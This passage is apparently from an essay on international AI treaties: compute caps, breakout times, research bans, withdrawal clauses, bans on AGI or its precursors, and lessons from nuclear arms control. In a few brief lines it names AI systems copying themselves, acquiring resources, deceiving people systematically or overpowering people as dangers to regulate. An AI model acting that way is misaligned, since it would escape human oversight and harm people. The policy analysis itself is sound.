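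Any party with credible evidence may also act before the Council has ruled. The draft allows sanctions, cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes, and the other parties promise not to treat a strike that follows its rules as aggression. Gathering chips into declared buildings makes them easier to monitor and to bomb. The threat of these measures might deter a small country, but it is much less likely to deter the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the most computing power, and the latter gives them the shortest breakout times.

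Inspectors could lengthen the breakout time by slowing the links between chips, because in 2025 training needed much faster links than running a finished model did. A party would then have to rewire the data centre before training. Modest limits may not be enough, since DeepSeek trained a strong model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slowed links. A treaty could set much stricter limits, but whether they worked would still depend on the algorithms available at the time, and the research ban would have to keep anyone from finding ways round them.

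Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would be far more effective. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because it would also end the useful work existing models do, and because they believe monitoring can be enough.

### Stockpiling everything except operations

If an AI treaty caps computation at a hundredth of the level it aims to prevent, a developer that stops at the cap still has 99 percent of the computation left to do. By comparison, a state with uranium enriched to 60 percent has only 2 percent of the separative work left to reach weapons grade. An AI treaty can therefore set its limit very early in the work, but a large data centre may be able to finish the remaining 99 percent in only a month.

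A party could also prepare without performing any forbidden operations or adding much to the total that inspectors count. It could collect and clean training data, write and test code on small models, and hire and train staff. If limits on chip production were loose, it could also buy more chips, and doubling the number would halve the time it needed to break out.

Better algorithms would be the most valuable thing to stockpile. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a task that once took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24, and 100,000 chips would finish it in about 26 hours. After a little over four years, it would fit under the cap. A single invention can also sharply reduce the compute required. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models,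 reduced it by a factor of 7.2, and another invention like it would cut the 29 days to four.

The research ban is therefore hard to leave out, even though it is the least popular part of the draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Uranium inspectors do not have this problem, because no discovery will let a state make a bomb from a hundredth of the usual material.

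Physicists know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how many operations would produce a superintelligence, or whether more operations alone would be enough. The figure of 10^26 is an illustration, and leading developers have already exceeded it. If the true figure were 10^28, 100,000 chips would take nearly eight years to reach it. Governments would therefore be relying on an estimate of breakout time that might be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

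A party would also not have to start from nothing, because the companies keep their existing models, which can help with research even without further training. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of the time could speed up such research much, but they warned that once models could, a treaty would need to control running them as well as training them. Anthropic has probably reached that point, since METR found that AI has sped up progress there. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

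### Designing a pause around time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal circulated for a pause that would first choose a breakout time, based on how much warning the world needs, and then set limits to preserve it. The 2015 Iran deal similarly aimed to keep Iran a year from the material for a bomb. Under the proposal, governments would permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a grave danger, such as AI that fully automates its own improvement or AI that helps someone release a new virus.

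Two to three years is longer than governments should need to respond, but the extra time allows for error. If a breakout estimated to take three years took only one, governments would still have a year to react.

The proposal assumes that progress speeds up as models improve, because models help build their successors. Suppose the danger lies at 100 on some scale, and developers advance 20 points a year between 60 and 80 but 40 points a year after that. A cap at 80 would leave six months' warning. A cap at 60 would leave 18 months, so lowering the cap by a quarter triples the warning. Negotiators could also allow a stronger model in exchange for halving the number of chips, which might leave as much time as allowing only a weaker model.

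The proposal estimates that full automation of AI research is one to two years away at the current pace, and it calls for destroying the parameters of some of the leading models, including GPT-6, to gain time. But it also estimates that the best downloadable models are only six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can destroy every copy of those. A team that started from a downloadable model and moved as fast as the leading companies would therefore need about 18 to 32 months to automate AI research fully. Because the low end of that range is under 24 months, governments would also have to restrict chips to be sure of at least that long.

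The target is also very hard to measure. An inspector can count chips, but "two years from danger" is a forecast, and each government would have a stake in what it forecast. Critics of earlier pause plans doubted that anyone could verify compliance or stop a country from acting alone, and a limit defined by time gives inspectors even less to check. Others pointed out that algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so a model that was safe to permit at the start might not stay safe. The usual reply is to keep testing the strongest permitted models and withdraw them if necessary, which works only if nobody has published the models' parameters.

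The September proposal accepts this and would let the overseeing authority lower the limit at any time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order companies to destroy their best permitted model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more measurable trigger. Regulators would lower a compute cap when a model matched an earlier model's test scores with less compute. The paper also suggests building limits into the chips themselves, although some of that technology is not ready.

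National law may change too slowly to keep up with a treaty's compute thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous. According to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, an ordinary American regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months to write, and a single judge can then block it. Congress could pass a law that adopted each new threshold automatically, but courts might not uphold it. In 2006 an American appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not law that American courts could enforce.

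### Leaving lawfully

A party can also wait for the ban to end, or withdraw from it, and then take the final step legally, as Japan did with its cruisers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable treaties end, including the naval, nuclear, biological and climate agreements. None of them defines the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

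Finke recommends a five-year compute cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it also lets developers plan for the day the pause ends. Finke warns that those who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing. If the number of chips doubled every year of a five-year pause and a data centre grew at the same pace, it would be 32 times as fast by the end, and a run that once took 29 days would take less than one. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce this danger, and so would the MIRI draft's limits on chip production.

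The notice period is four months, compared with two years under the Washington Naval Treaty. It is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that gets enough chips to catch up. But the short notice would also help a member planning to break out. If it gave notice on 1 January and had 100,000 chips waiting, it could lawfully start training on 1 May and reach 10^26 operations by the end of the month. If it waited out the notice period, the other members would have five months' warning instead of one.

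Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member could then generally withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. It could also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's success could count as one. But this ground covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators of an AI treaty would certainly have discussed outsiders catching up.

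Conditions for relaxing the cap would also be thresholds, and companies would have a strong incentive to meet them nominally. Finke expects companies to try to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, opponents of AI could also cause one to keep the ban in place. A panel of experts would be harder to game, but governments might refuse to be bound by its opinion.

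### Banning the outcome or the precursors

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, and define it as AI that could lead to human extinction. Critics object that such a ban can't be enforced in time, because nobody can prove that a system meets the definition until the disaster happens. They would instead ban specific precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. They would also hold developers liable whatever their intentions, and set penalties too high to treat as a business expense.

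Nuclear law combines a broad ban on the outcome with narrower controls on precursors, and the MIRI draft does the same. These critics often say that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning exact quantities of material and exact missile ranges, which is only partly right. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no such quantities. Inspectors use the figure the critics cite, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, only as a guide, and the limit on missile range applies only to exports.

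A ban's effect also depends on which acts it forbids. The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers selling, deploying or using certain systems, but not building them. An AGI ban worded the same way would let a company build the whole system and keep it ready to release. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because it also forbids development.

*What could a policy banning AGI look like* asks whether a vague definition is a serious obstacle. Courts apply vague terms all the time, and a company can't aim to stop just short of a line it can't locate. The risk is that a court makes a mistake. Society can survive an occasional wrong verdict in a fraud case, but it might not survive a wrong ruling that a system falls outside the ban. An authority could instead forbid all systems except those that developers had shown to be incapable of serious harm. Taken literally, that would ban much ordinary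 software until someone had tested it, so the authority would need to exempt whole classes at the start, such as kinds of program that have existed for decades.

Scher and colleagues define AI broadly, and they admit that their definition may cover spellcheckers. They chose it because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent a technique that did the same job but wasn't called machine learning.

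### Europe's case for latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that European countries deliberately develop "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly if foreign suppliers cut them off. Outsiders usually treat such a capacity as a danger, but Europe depends on American and Chinese AI and could lose access to it in a crisis. Matching the leaders would cost too much, and they cite an estimate that a fully independent European technology base would take $300 billion and a decade.

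The proposal follows the example of Japan's nuclear latency. A group of willing countries would distil and adapt downloadable models in a permanent laboratory, share data and computing power, and develop their own experts. Governments would practise switching from one supplier's model to another's. The countries would also agree in advance on what counted as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, to avoid arguing about it during one.

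Ward-Jackson and McBride do not say how long "quickly" is. Computation may not be the slowest part. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, which 10,000 chips could perform in about nine days at the speed assumed above. Assembling the data and a team that has done it before would take far longer, so it makes sense that the plan gives so much attention to people.

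No law forbids Europe from training a large model, so this latency does not evade a ban. Europe would stop short to save money, and could reassure its neighbours by doing everything in the open. But under the MIRI draft a model of that size would be illegal, and keeping chips, data and engineers ready to build one would look like preparing to break out. Countries that acquired AI latency now would also have more to give up if they later signed such a treaty, and might bargain harder over it.

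### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Many critics say the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to be useful. Hatz argues that it can help even where they differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings from past failures, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously.

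Of the methods used in nuclear arms control, controlling physical inputs applies best to AI. Chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that are hard to make, and few companies can produce the most advanced ones. In a study of nuclear arms control, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

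In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. China might see an AI cap in much the same way, because its models trail American ones by about seven months on the estimate Finke uses. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by giving China an equal vote and a veto, but American companies would still own the better models when training stopped.

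Unlike nuclear material, a model's parameters can be copied. A thief who takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium can make about one bomb with it, but a thief who copies a model's parameters can give copies to anyone. A single leak could therefore shorten the breakout time of every country and company with enough chips to use the model. Ideas can leak too, and Hatz reports that Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the wartime American bomb project that even security as tight as that project's would not keep rivals far behind. If Ord is right, a research ban could slow the spread of better algorithms but would probably not stop it.

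AI also has far more uses than highly enriched uranium. A strict limit on it would deprive far more people of something they want, and an inspector checking what a data centre was doing might learn the secrets of a bank, a hospital or an army. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with spacecraft.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, so a state might sign an AI treaty sincerely and then discover that one of its own companies had been preparing to break out. The state could use its courts and police against the company, so it could respond much faster than it could to a foreign government. Governments also have not yet agreed on what AI might do, whereas they agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were dangerous.

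### Unworkable, or worse than nothing

People who think superintelligence is a fantasy see no point in a ban or pause on AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets that disagreement aside and considers objections that apply even if the danger is real.

Safety research might make little progress during a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and spent their time on theory and philosophical argument that achieved little. By that reasoning, safety research advances together with the models, so a pause in developing models would slow it too. The argument is weaker now that researchers have very capable systems, which they could study for years without training larger ones. However, they could not check whether their methods would still work on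 larger models.

Scher and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same problem. If a method for controlling AI fails on a system able to overpower people, nobody can try again, so they want researchers to have as much time as possible before the first attempt. They accept that a short pause in which AI did much of the safety research might work, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

A pause that only careful countries observed could also help careless ones catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They conclude that the treaty has to cover the whole world. A sceptic can accept the same estimates and conclude that a treaty with gaps would leave less careful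 countries in control of the most powerful AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an earlier debate about pausing AI. Participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would include a ban on models above roughly GPT-4's compute, monitoring of chips, and export bans against countries that did not join. They disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would do good, and when it should begin and end.

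*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests a milder agreement with ceilings and timetables, because major arms-control treaties used such measures and did not demand an immediate stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he would prefer one if it bound competitors too. A ceiling that rose on a published schedule would make breaking out less tempting, because a party that waited could soon take the same step legally. But it would also bring every party closer each year to the capability level they fear, and governments would have to decide when to stop raising the ceiling without knowing where that level is.
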